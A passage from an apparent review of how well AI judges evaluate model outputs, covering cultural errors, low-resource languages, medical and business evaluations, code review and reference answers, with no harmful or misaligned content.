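Only two people read each response. The 44 readers came mainly from universities and an online recruitment site. Twenty-eight were under 25, and nobody outside the American group was older than 44. Thirteen of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Older Indonesians might object to different details than students do, and the collection would not contain those errors.

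Requiring all the human validators to agree makes the remaining errors more credible, but it removes errors that only some members of a culture would notice. A judge that reported one of the removed errors would be marked wrong, which would lower its precision. AI models suggested errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the judges in the test, also rewrote the explanations, merged duplicates and sorted the errors into types. Its sorting agreed with a person's (κ = 0.56) about as well as two people's agreed with each other (κ = 0.59), so the boundaries between types are uncertain for people too.

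The scores also don't show which countries the judges understand best. The average F1 was lowest for American responses (0.21) and highest for Bangladeshi responses in Bengali (0.42), although models were surely trained on more text about the United States. The American responses had the largest share of thick errors, while the Bengali ones contained many straightforward language mistakes.

### Why checking facts and norms misses thick errors

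One possible alternative to asking local readers is to check each response against written sources. In one test, the researchers had a model list the cultural claims in each sentence and look for evidence. For example, if a character's mother makes paratha in the morning, the claim is that paratha is a common breakfast food in Bangladesh. The F1 was 0.20 with Wikipedia as the source and 0.12 with Google Search. These scores probably understate how well the method catches cultural errors, because many of the marked errors were language mistakes, which a fact check would not find.

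Even so, fact checking has a more basic weakness. In 2,122 sentences, the search supported a claim although people had marked the passage as wrong. One response used the Korean word "han" in a description of funerals. The search confirmed that han is a Korean concept of collective grief, but checking the definition could not reveal that the word was out of place, because the feeling is historical and much broader than mourning for someone who has died.

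In norm checking, a response passes if it agrees with a documented custom. Of 210 responses, 98 passed, but these still contained an average of 6.08 errors each, compared with 8.63 in the responses that failed. One response passed because it matched the observation that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet. But it also claimed that Korean bakeries put black garlic in chocolate truffles and ice cream, which Korean raters did not recognise as desserts anyone makes.

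AI judges can apply a cultural norm well when they are given it. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two AI judges and three people decided whether responses were consistent with a documented norm. The AI judges agreed with individual people at a κ of 0.72 and 0.73, and when they disagreed, the AI judge was usually stricter. The test used only 65 responses, but it suggests that norm checking fails mainly because a norm covers only a small part of a response.

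### Languages with fewer resources

AI judges have less training data in languages with little digital text, and researchers often do not check how much this matters. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges in several languages or in a less-resourced one. In 23, researchers compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language, but not always in the languages where a check was most needed. One team built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without such a comparison used judges on less-resourced languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá.

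The same review cites evidence that good results in English do not carry over to other languages. In a study of 25 languages, AI judges' verdicts were inconsistent across languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3 and particularly poor results in less-resourced languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem. Another study found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, especially in less-resourced languages and those that do not use the Latin alphabet. The reviewed papers date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better, but confirming this would require a new check in each language.

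The review recommends that people rate at least a small sample as a check, and that researchers report who those people are. It also advises using older automatic measures where they work equally well, and treating skill in a language separately from knowledge of its culture.

A test in Igbo, a language with about 30 million speakers in Nigeria, illustrates the need to judge cultural accuracy separately from language quality. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. An expert native speaker and an AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 1,238 answers from seven models. They agreed closely on the quality of the language (κ of 0.83) but hardly at all on whether the cultural content was true (κ below 0.12). The AI judge was much too lenient on cultural content.

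That low kappa may be partly due to the expert's scores, which averaged about 0.1 or less out of 2 for every model. Kappa is often low when nearly all the scores are the same. There was also only one expert, so we don't know how far a second would have agreed. But the judge was probably lenient because it lacked the knowledge to spot wrong descriptions of customs. When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the questions itself, the expert rated only 26% of its answers fully correct.

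The evidence from Bangla (Bengali) is harder to interpret. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) reports on 17 models that labelled 5,000 online comments as one of five kinds of hateful content or as not hateful. None of the models met the researchers' standard for a human-like annotator, which they based partly on a study with 55 people. Some models changed their labels when the prompt gave them a different identity. GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels differed in 31% of cases depending on whether the prompt called it a journalist. For the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, the difference between a female and a non-female identity was under 1%.

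All 17 models are old, and the categories overlap on purpose. A comment demanding that a man be beaten with shoes counts as violence, but "offensive" would also be a reasonable label. Forcing a judge to choose one label can make it seem worse than it is, as also happens with value-laden ratings. A more lasting result is that most models gave reasons that closely resembled people's by automatic measures of similarity, even when their labels were wrong. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that these measures tend to give almost everything a high score, but a fluent explanation in Bangla is still poor evidence that the label is right.

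### Whether better data will close the gap

These may only be gaps in knowledge, which developers can fill. Models are learning more about local culture. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local culture that native speakers had written in 11 language groups. GPT-5.2 answered 44.5% correctly, the later GPT-5.5 answered 55.1%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 67.9%. An AI judge marked the answers, but its prompt included the correct answer, so it did not need to know the culture. A developer could similarly tell the Igbo judge what a kola nut in five parts means.

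*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) goes further and proposes using language models to produce thick descriptions on a large scale. If that worked, a judge could read about what jasmine means in Indonesia before reading the story. *Culture in the Code* is more sceptical of technical remedies and argues that treating bias as a problem of insufficient data is itself thin, because it ignores what the bias means to the people involved.

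Giving a model more information has had mixed results. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025), a Gemini model searched the web before answering. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Ethiopia rose from 60.3% to 74.2%. Search results showed, for instance, that "coffee" can be the right answer to a question about the country's most popular sports team, because a club there has that name. But the model also chose stereotyped answers more often. It also wrote stories about ten countries, and nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. Searching made no significant difference to the ratings.

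The experiment tested a small, older model as a writer, and a judge might make better use of the same information. Searching also sometimes led the model to summarise a topic instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings. The result is therefore weak evidence against search in general, but it shows that more facts about a country don't necessarily make a story seem right to people who live there.

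#### Missing knowledge and people's responses

The objection is strongest for errors that a written fact would have prevented. Several errors in *JuICE* are of this kind, including some that count as thick. The Indonesian government recognises six religions, so a judge given the list could notice that two are missing. A prompt can also include jasmine's association with funerals, although the judge might then object to jasmine at a ceremony where it belongs.

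An evaluator can measure how much of the gap between an AI judge and human evaluators comes from missing knowledge. People mark and explain the errors in one set of responses, and the judge receives those explanations before judging a new set. If it then finds most of the errors that people find in the new set, without many more false alarms, it had mainly lacked information.

Some cultural knowledge is hard to write down, so a rubric can't cover all of it. Participants in the South Asian workshops often knew that an image was wrong but could say only that it had a certain "vibe". An automated judge might still learn from examples, but local people would have to rate them first. This approach helped with health answers in three Indian languages.

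They would also have to renew them, because a community's response can change. A Punjabi participant remembered her mother and grandmother covering their heads, but said she no longer saw women do so even in villages. An image of women with covered heads would once have looked right to her. A Pakistani participant thought another image showed the country as it was in the 1970s. A judge trained on older text and pictures might approve both images, even if everything in its sources were true.

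In other cases, participants had no settled response for a judge to learn. Participants in Pakistan disagreed about images of women in traditional clothes. One thought the images should reflect the culture rather than a small minority, while another wanted at least one picture in four to show a modern woman. Some wanted to counter stereotypes with clean, modern streets, and others wanted the stray cats and electricity poles left in. Qadri and colleagues found that the discussion itself helped shape what participants wanted. A judge could have listed these positions in advance, but it could not have reported the group's conclusion before the group had reached one.

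Nationality alone does not qualify someone to give these responses. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz in Skardu, including contests to break each other's eggs. Another had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi. Someone from Lahore, like an AI judge, could miss errors in a story about Skardu, so an evaluator has to recruit raters from the community that the output describes or is meant to serve. A developer can record the meaning of a kola nut once and reuse it for years, but has to ask some readers in Skardu whether they find this year's stories convincing.

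## Judgements that depend on local and professional knowledge

A rating may also depend on facts that local people know and outsiders don't. Suppose a community health worker in a Rwandan village asks a chatbot what to do about a child with a fever, and the chatbot recommends a blood test at the health centre. The same answer is good advice if the centre can do the test, but may delay treatment if the nearest place that can do it is a day's journey away.

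Rating this answer requires a contextual judgement, one that depends on facts about the setting that the text does not contain. Professionals make such judgements routinely, as when the engineers who maintain a program recognise which changes would cause trouble later. Contextual judgements differ from value-laden ones because the missing facts can settle a disagreement. Two doctors who disagree about the blood test, for example, can phone the health centre. An AI judge could use the same information if someone put it in the prompt.

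Two medical studies from 2026 suggest that the prompt's contents matter a great deal. Both tested similar AI judges in African health services, but they reached opposite conclusions.

### Health advice in Rwanda

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,609 questions that 101 community health workers recorded in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. Five models and local clinicians answered the questions. Six general practitioners from a district hospital then rated the answers to 524 of the questions from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, understanding of the local context and potential for demographic bias. Two clinicians rated each answer separately, then discussed any scores more than one point apart.

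In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) gave the same answers to five AI judges: Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, and the open models GPT-OSS and MedGemma, the latter a medical model. The prompt contained the rubric and four examples of human scores, but no reference answers or Rwandan clinical guidelines.

Pairs of AI judges agreed at an average κ of 0.53, pairs of clinicians at 0.32, and pairs of one AI judge and one clinician at 0.22, using a version of κ that counts large disagreements more heavily. Which group was more consistent depends on the statistic. Williams and colleagues conclude that the AI judges were, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55 for the clinicians and 0.50 for the AI judges. The groups were level on alpha when the researchers left out Gemini, which was far more generous than the other AI judges. The clinicians' discussions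 had also raised their agreement. On both statistics, agreement was lowest when the comparison included both groups, so clinicians and AI judges probably applied partly different standards.

The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude, the best judge, was equivalent on four of the eleven criteria. The best jury, a weighted average of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma, was equivalent on five. But the researchers chose its weights to match the same clinicians' scores, so it might do worse on new answers. A jury with equal weights was equivalent on only one criterion.

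Even equivalence on this test doesn't mean a judge could replace a clinician. If clinicians gave one answer a 3 and another a 5, a judge that gave the first a 5 and the second a 3 would have the same average score.

All the AI judges failed on demographic bias. They gave almost all of the roughly 3,000 answers a perfect score, while the clinicians saw some potential for bias by characteristics such as age, gender or wealth. This looks like a shared blind spot, although nobody checked independently whether the clinicians were right. The judges did not fail in the same way when rating understanding of the local context, so a general ignorance of Rwanda does not fully explain the problem.

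Switching from English to Kinyarwanda had mixed effects. On the 108 questions that clinicians rated in Kinyarwanda, the gap between the judge's average scores and the clinicians' was larger than in English by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude. Gemini's result was uncertain, GPT-OSS came closer to the clinicians, and the equally weighted jury barely changed. The English ratings covered different questions, so language may not be the only cause of these differences.

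Cost is the strongest argument for the AI judges. Claude, the most expensive of them, cost about 12 cents per answer, while a clinician's assessment cost $9.17. Rutunda and colleagues calculated that checking one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the clinicians' fee.

#### The clinicians' preference for human answers

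Williams and colleagues also report that the clinicians favoured answers written by people. The odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times as high for those answers, a stronger preference than any AI judge showed for answers from its own model family. This seems to contradict the earlier paper on the same ratings, in which Rutunda and colleagues found that every model outscored the local clinicians on all eleven criteria. Gemini 2, for example, scored 0.83 points higher on average than the general practitioners.

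Both results can be true if the preference is relative, meaning that the clinicians marked human answers down less than the AI judges did. The clinicians may have been lenient towards colleagues or recognised that a brief answer is often enough for a health worker. The AI judges may also have contributed to the difference, because the human answers were shorter and Claude and Gemini favoured long answers much more than the clinicians did. The ratings alone cannot show which group was biased.

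### Hospital diagnoses in South Africa

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) used 300 real cases from South African public health care. For each case, a panel of two specialists studied the full records, agreed on a diagnosis and wrote down their reasoning. They then scored an AI model's diagnosis of the same patient from 1 to 5 on four aspects: the diagnosis itself, the list of other possible diagnoses, the clinical reasoning and patient safety. They also scored 30 diagnoses by the treating doctors.

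A jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored the same diagnoses. For comparison, second panels of specialists rescored 30 of the AI models' diagnoses. The table shows how closely the jury's and the second panels' rankings matched those of the first panels (Spearman's ρ).

| Aspect | Jury and first panels (about 330 diagnoses) | Second and first panels (30 diagnoses) |
|---|---|---|
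| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other possible diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The figures for the second panels are very uncertain, and the true value for the diagnosis itself could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.67. But the jury also had the higher correlations on the 30 diagnoses that everyone scored, so it probably followed the first panels at least as well as other specialists did.

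The jury's scores were on average 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than the first panels'. The researchers corrected this with isotonic regression, which uses human-rated examples to convert each jury score into the panel score it usually matches, without reversing the order of any two scores. They found no self-preference, as judges scored diagnoses from their own company's models at most 0.04 points higher than others, a difference small enough to be chance.

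#### Dangerous diagnoses that the jury missed

Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the first panel gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2, meaning dangerous, and another evaluator scored its safety at least three points higher. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, and the second panels made it on 16.7%. But the second panels had scored only two of the nine diagnoses on which any evaluator made a severe error, so their 16.7% represents one or two mistakes.

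The jury's strictness also helped lower this rate. A judge that gives low safety scores to everything will rarely call a dangerous diagnosis safe, but it will raise more false alarms, which the rate doesn't count. The researchers calculated the rate before correcting the jury's scores, and the correction could have increased the rate.

The three models often missed the same dangers. At least one model made a severe error on eight diagnoses, and at least two did on five of these. The jury's average score was still too high on four, so the jury did no better than o3 alone. One would expect this from judges with a low effective number of votes.

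The jury made one of these errors because the prompt left out the patient's age. The first panel had given a stroke diagnosis a low safety score because doctors manage strokes differently in younger and older patients. A more capable model would have had the same problem, but adding the age to the prompt might have solved it. In another case, the specialists wrongly penalised a model for omitting tuberculosis, which it had listed.

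### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely explanation is that the South African judges received the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning for every case as a reference answer. They only had to decide how far another diagnosis departed from it, whereas the judges in the Rwandan study had to work out for themselves what a good answer would be. The South African evaluation still depended on human judgement, but the specialists provided it by writing the reference answers instead of rating every output.

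The references may also explain why the judges showed no self-preference, since earlier research suggests that judges favour their own wrong answers mainly on questions they cannot answer.

The studies also used different measures of success. The Rwandan study required a judge's average score to be within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. Before correction, the South African jury would have failed that test on all four aspects. The jury also had an easier human standard to match, because the second panels had not seen the full case records, while the Rwandan clinicians had seen the same questions as the respondents and had discussed their scores.

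These differences probably don't explain everything. In Rwanda, AI judges also agreed less with clinicians about the order of the answers than clinicians did with each other (0.24 against 0.37 on Kendall's τ, another rank correlation), although the discussions may have raised the clinicians' agreement with each other. A correction that preserves the order would not close that gap. Neither study tested the same judges with and without reference answers, so the size of the reference answers' effect is unknown. Rouillard and colleagues could measure it by running their jury again without the specialists' diagnoses.

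#### The advantages and risks of writing references

A reference answer can be used to score every model that attempts the same case, without a new specialist rating for each output. The South African jury used the specialists' 300 references to score another 3,034 diagnoses from ten models. To score these themselves, the specialists would have had to give about ten times as many ratings as they already had.

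An error in a reference affects every score that depends on it. An evaluator could have saved money by using the diagnoses recorded by the doctors who treated the South African patients as references, but the specialists disagreed with 137 of those 300 diagnoses. That share is unusually high because the researchers deliberately included many cases in which all the AI models disagreed with the treating doctor. Still, in such cases a judge given a wrong reference could penalise a model for a correct diagnosis.

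AI judges can help find errors in reference answers. When Rouillard and colleagues used the treating doctors' diagnoses as references, specialists were most likely to reject those diagnoses in the cases with the lowest safety scores. If several models differ from a reference in ways that an AI judge considers dangerous, an expert should check the reference before anyone concludes that the models are wrong.

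### HealthBench and criteria for a single conversation

A full reference answer works best when there is one correct diagnosis. Medical advice can be good in many ways, so OpenAI's HealthBench, a test based on conversations about health, uses criteria instead. Physicians wrote the criteria, most of which apply to only one conversation each. A criterion might require the answer to name a certain medicine and dose. An AI judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Because the physicians have already made much of the contextual judgement, the AI judge has a narrower reading task.

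Williams and colleagues note that the HealthBench team found GPT-4.1 equivalent to physicians on all 34 criteria it checked. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B. Gemma's verdicts scored an F1 of 0.698 against those of individual physicians, averaged across "met" and "not met". Physicians scored 0.672 when compared in the same way with colleagues who had judged the same answer.

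However, these checks cover only the 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer tells someone to seek emergency care. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria were written for a single conversation. An AI judge's strictness can depend on the type of criterion. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the general criteria but more lenient on the specific ones. An AI judge's agreement with physicians on general criteria is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on the specific ones, which account for most of the verdicts in a HealthBench score.

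Matching physicians is also a modest achievement when physicians often disagree with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a clinician-reviewed version for Japan, found that two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of items (κ of 0.51). On 52 conversations from the original English check, its AI judges reached an F1 of 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 for physicians, so the result in *MeditronFO* does not hold for every judge and sample. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of the original cases had verdicts from only two physicians, so when they disagreed, there was no majority to settle who was right.

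Precise criteria also do not guarantee that AI judges will agree. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), three strong models from different families graded pairs of answers on HealthBench's criteria. All three agreed on which answer won, or that the pair was tied, in only about 38% of cases.

Explicit criteria still seem to help AI judges agree with experts. In their review of clinical studies, Li and colleagues found 13 that reported how often an AI judge agreed with experts, with figures ranging from 66% to 96%. Agreement was generally higher for well-defined tasks with explicit rubrics than for open-ended ones. For example, it was 89% for checking individual facts in accounts of hospital stays and 73% for mental-health counselling. Agreement also depended on the human standard used. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

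### Business decisions

The same method can supply professional knowledge outside medicine. In *EuroExec*, 47 experts from four areas of business wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover. For example, the checklist for a question about a personnel decision in Germany might include a step involving the works council, which represents employees, so a judge using the checklist doesn't need to know beforehand that a good answer should include that step.

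The checklists made the experts more consistent. Two experts' general ratings of the same answer correlated at only 0.29, but their scores for how much of the checklist it covered correlated at 0.52.

The AI judge, DeepSeek V4-Pro, agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other (a Kendall's τ of 0.51 against 0.43 on the checklist, and 0.48 against 0.35 on the general ratings). The researchers attribute this to its more extreme scores, but Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the scores, so DeepSeek's order may really have been closer to a typical expert's than another expert's was.

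DeepSeek ranked all six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the gaps between them. According to the experts, the best model covered 61.9% of the checklist points and the worst 37.8%. DeepSeek's figures were 61.0% and 27.2%.

Writing the checklists took considerable work. The checklist writers had to revise a question or its checklist until an AI model covered no more than 60% of the points, which took about 30 attempts on average. This procedure also favours points that models tend to miss, so the models' low scores may exaggerate how often they fail in ordinary business use. Rating the six answers to one question took even more work, around five hours.

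### Code that passes its tests

Software tests also apply human-written standards, but without any judge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared their results with human review. Neither comparison included an AI judge, so they show only what people add to automated tests. People may add less to a good AI judge.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' developers. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests for the new code, and three had missing or poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four.

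METR (2026) ran a larger comparison with maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes meant to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

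METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

Some of the rejected changes did not follow the project's standards or were needlessly long, though the same code might be acceptable in another project. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem, so the tests had also missed ordinary errors. The models had only one attempt and received no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far behind current models. METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of the faults.

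Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that is equally valid. Some requirements may appear only in long discussions between maintainers and contributors, which the model never sees. METR found little sign of tests rejecting good work in a small check of 27 problems, where only one had a change that failed the tests but won maintainers' approval.

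An AI judge could probably catch many of the contextual faults if its prompt included the project's written standards and past discussions. It would have more trouble with plans the maintainers had never written down. Researchers could test this by having an AI judge assess the 296 changes in METR's reviews and comparing its verdicts with the maintainers'. They should not expect perfect agreement, because the maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted.

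## Situations that are new to the judge

A project's written standards help an AI judge only if they cover the case it has to judge. A novel scenario is a case that neither the judge's training nor the rubric covered. A case can be new in several ways, and a human evaluator is not always the remedy.

Suppose the railway has just changed its timetable, so the train to the grandmother now takes 80 minutes and arrives at 16:10. A judge that learned the old timetable would approve a message giving the arrival time as 16:25. The judge makes this error because it lacks a new fact, and giving it the current timetable would fix the error.

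Suppose a user asks for the cheapest route through six countries, and the judge has every fare but can't work out the answer. It needs a route that someone has already checked, or a program that can check one. In other cases, the rubric lacks a criterion. For example, a model that can send messages itself might send a warm, accurate one at three in the morning. If the rubric covers only accuracy and warmth, the judge will pass it. Someone has to look at what the model did and add a criterion for timing.

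### Facts newer than the judge's training

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, so without help the model can only guess about later events. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates models' cutoff dates, gives the example of the boxer George Foreman, who died on 21 March 2025. A model with an earlier cutoff may answer that Foreman is still alive, and an AI judge may give this plausible answer a high score.

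A reference answer can supply a fact the judge lacks, but this helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges whether other answers matched the new references. Some replacements were plausible, such as changing the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. Others were random, such as changing him to someone unconnected with football. On a dataset that includes questions about changing facts, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97% to 64% with random replacements and from 98% to 90% with plausible ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points in either case.

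The plausible replacements are more like real news, since a new champion or minister is usually someone who could have held the position. The judges also accepted replacements most readily on questions about fast-changing facts. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not remove the problem, but GPT-5's results suggest that a recent judge will usually accept a new fact in the reference answer.

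#### Search and records

Writing a reference answer for every question is expensive, so a judge might search the web instead. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) present a system that splits an answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each and gives the results to the judge. They tested it on pairs of long factual answers after inserting errors into one answer of each pair.

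With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the sound answer 63% of the time without search and 81% with it. With a more detailed prompt that asked it to write its own answer first, it scored 78% without search and 80% with it. Three non-expert human raters averaged 77% when they did not call a tie. The better prompt alone improved GPT-4o's score almost as much as search did. But the test was not limited to recent facts, and search should help more when the judge cannot already know the answer.

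Search helps a model only if it reads what it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23% of open questions about them correctly. With search, models sometimes relied on the short previews in the results without opening any page. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that searches could make the same mistake.

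A more expensive judge cannot make up for missing information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that told a user its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that was given only this answer found no fault in three attempts. When it was also given the sources, it found that one of them included a price range. In a larger test of three judges, the best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst reached 0.775 with it, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of at least ten.

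Incomplete information can be worse than none if the judge takes it to be complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet standards, which newer documents often replace. Judges had to notice when an answer cited a standard that was no longer in force. They saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents, but no sentence mentioning the replacement. In some tests they also saw an entry from an official-looking record. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this record, so it listed some replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

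| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

When warned that the record was incomplete, all the judges except Gemma again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching. The warning also brought back false alarms about old documents that were still valid. The test covers one type of document and one type of error, and Shah and colleagues do not claim that judges generally defer to records. They also did not test people, who might trust an official record too.

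A person who has not heard the news has no advantage over an AI judge with an old training cutoff. There is little evidence on whether people use new information better than AI judges do. *BlindToChange* (2026), which tests whether AI agents notice events after their cutoffs, comes close to providing some. To check the study's AI judge, one of the researchers relabelled a sample of 100 responses it had accepted and 100 it had rejected, without seeing its verdicts. But the study counted the researcher's labels as correct, so the check could not show cases where the judge was right and the researcher was wrong.

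### Tasks the judge cannot solve itself

Some tasks are too hard for a judge even when it has all the facts. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studied such tasks with 160 questions written by finance professionals. One question asks how a lease affects Abigail's accounts for 2023. She leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the nine months to December cost $7,875. She has paid only $3,000 of this, so her accounts must also show the $4,875 she still owes. A judge that treated the first payment as the whole expense would mark this correct answer wrong.

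Six models answered these questions, along with 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from an older test. Three people marked each answer, with finance professionals marking the finance answers. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges, choosing which of two answers was correct. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human markers (κ) on questions it had answered correctly itself and on those it had answered incorrectly.

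| Reference answer in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged well mainly on questions it could answer itself. Using its own answer as the reference made it worse on the questions it got wrong, probably because it graded other answers against its mistake. A human-written reference nearly closed the gap between the questions it could answer and those it couldn't. Human-written references also improved every other judge tested, and a small judge with one could outperform GPT-4o without one.

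A person does not have to write the reference, as long as it is correct. The researchers compared different references on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, κ was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had verified, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a wrong one. Verification is important because models can make mistakes when they write references. The researchers checked the older test's 40 reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

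These results support having people check references, but they don't show that a person would catch more errors than a judge when neither has a reference. The human markers had the reference answers and could look things up, and Krumdick and colleagues did not test how well these professionals would mark without a reference. The professionals had also spent about an hour writing and verifying each question and answer, far longer than a rater normally spends on one output.

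A reference answer also helps less when a good answer can take many forms, as with medical advice. Kumar and colleagues found that references helped judges on questions with a single correct answer. But for news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the source article removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from seeing the article. The judge presumably treated acceptable differences from the reference as errors.

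The judges in *No Free Labels* are old, and current ones could probably answer most of its questions, but the models being evaluated have also improved. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* examines methods that use a smaller number of verified labels to correct the judge's biases across many AI verdicts. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no such method can reduce the number of verified labels needed by more than half. Evaluating the strongest new model may therefore remain expensive however good judges become, unless the answers can be verified cheaply.

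#### Proof checking in mathematics

In mathematics, a program called a proof checker, such as Lean, can test whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The proof must be written in a formal language that leaves no steps for the reader to fill in. If a step relies on a wrong sign, the checker normally rejects it. The checker does not need to find the proof itself, so it can verify results that no AI judge and few mathematicians could assess.

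Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. If a definition contains a mistake, the checker may correctly verify a proof of a different or trivial result. An AI judge can help with this comparison, which is usually much easier than checking the whole proof. The hardest mathematics may therefore need less human evaluation for correctness than an ordinary essay does.

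But many mathematicians hope to understand a result as well as prove it. Two proofs of the same theorem can both pass Lean, while only one shows why the theorem is true or gives mathematicians an idea they can use elsewhere.

If the goal is human understanding, an evaluator has to test what people understand after reading a proof. For example, mathematicians could read one of two proofs and then try to solve a related problem. An AI judge might learn to predict the results, but its predictions would be least certain for proofs unlike any that mathematicians had read before. Whether understanding should be the goal is a separate decision about values. An engineer who only needs to know that an algorithm works may be satisfied with the proof checker's result.

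### Failures that no rubric lists

People often discover what they want from an output only after seeing some bad ones. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). In their study, nine professionals who worked with language models used a program called EvalGen to build automatic checks for a model's output. The model had to extract the names of people, organisations and other entities from tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, the participants marked sample outputs as good or bad, and the program chose the checks that best matched their marks.

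Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag "#Nike" into "Nike", and began to wonder whether a name from a hashtag should count at all. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine the criteria before judging outputs.

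This conclusion is stronger than their evidence. The participants had one short session with an unfamiliar task, and might have settled on stable criteria with more time. The researchers doubt this because participants changed their criteria in response to particular outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) studied criteria from domain experts, lay users and a language model, and found a problem with letting outputs shape criteria. Seeing outputs led people to add some criteria, but experts and lay users also dropped others, perhaps because the examples had narrowed their attention. For example, someone who has just read five long answers may add a rule about length and forget one about accuracy.

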